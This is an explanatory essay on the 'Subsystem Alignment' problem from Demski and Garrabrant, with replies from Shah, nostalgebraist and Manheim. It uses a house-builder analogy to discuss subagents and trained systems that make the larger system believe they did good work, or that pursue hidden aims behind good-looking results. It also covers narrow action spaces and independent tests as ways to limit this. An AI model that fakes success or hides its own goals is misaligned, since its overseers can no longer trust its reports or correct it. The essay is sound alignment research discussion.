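In *Subsystem Alignment*, an essay from MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) ask how to build an agent from parts that don't work against each other. If an agent that builds houses creates a subagent to build the stairs, the subagent should care about stairs in the context of a house, not just about stairs, so that its subgoal "points back" to the main one. But if the subagent has to understand everything about the house, the agent has only created a second house-builder, and the problem is no smaller.

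A subagent that wants its stairs accepted can build good ones or make the rest of the system believe that it has. It is hard to specify a subgoal that requires actually building good stairs without giving the subagent the system's whole goal. Demski and Garrabrant think this may be manageable when people design the parts or an agent sets a subgoal explicitly. They worry more about training, which searches through many possible systems and may select one that produces good-looking results but pursues its own aims.

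Readers of the essay suggested limits that make the puzzle less severe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people pursue subgoals for a limited time and by ordinary means. For example, Shah tries to write a good post without rechecking every word or making good posts a lifelong aim. Another reader, who builds machine-learning models and writes as nostalgebraist, noted that a part of a system can often do its job with a very narrow set of possible actions. If it can only choose which items to show a user, it can't do much harm, however clever it is.

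Both limits leave a stair-builder fewer ways to deceive anyone. An independent test can do more if the builder can't influence it. If someone else loads the stairs with weights, the easiest way to pass may be to build them well. David Manheim, who studies how measures fail, raised a problem that remains even then. If the larger system can't pass on its full objective, the part may lack information it needs, however honest or limited it is. A builder with two days, one room and a strict load test can still build stairs too steep for the person who will live there, because nobody mentioned that person and the test only used weights.
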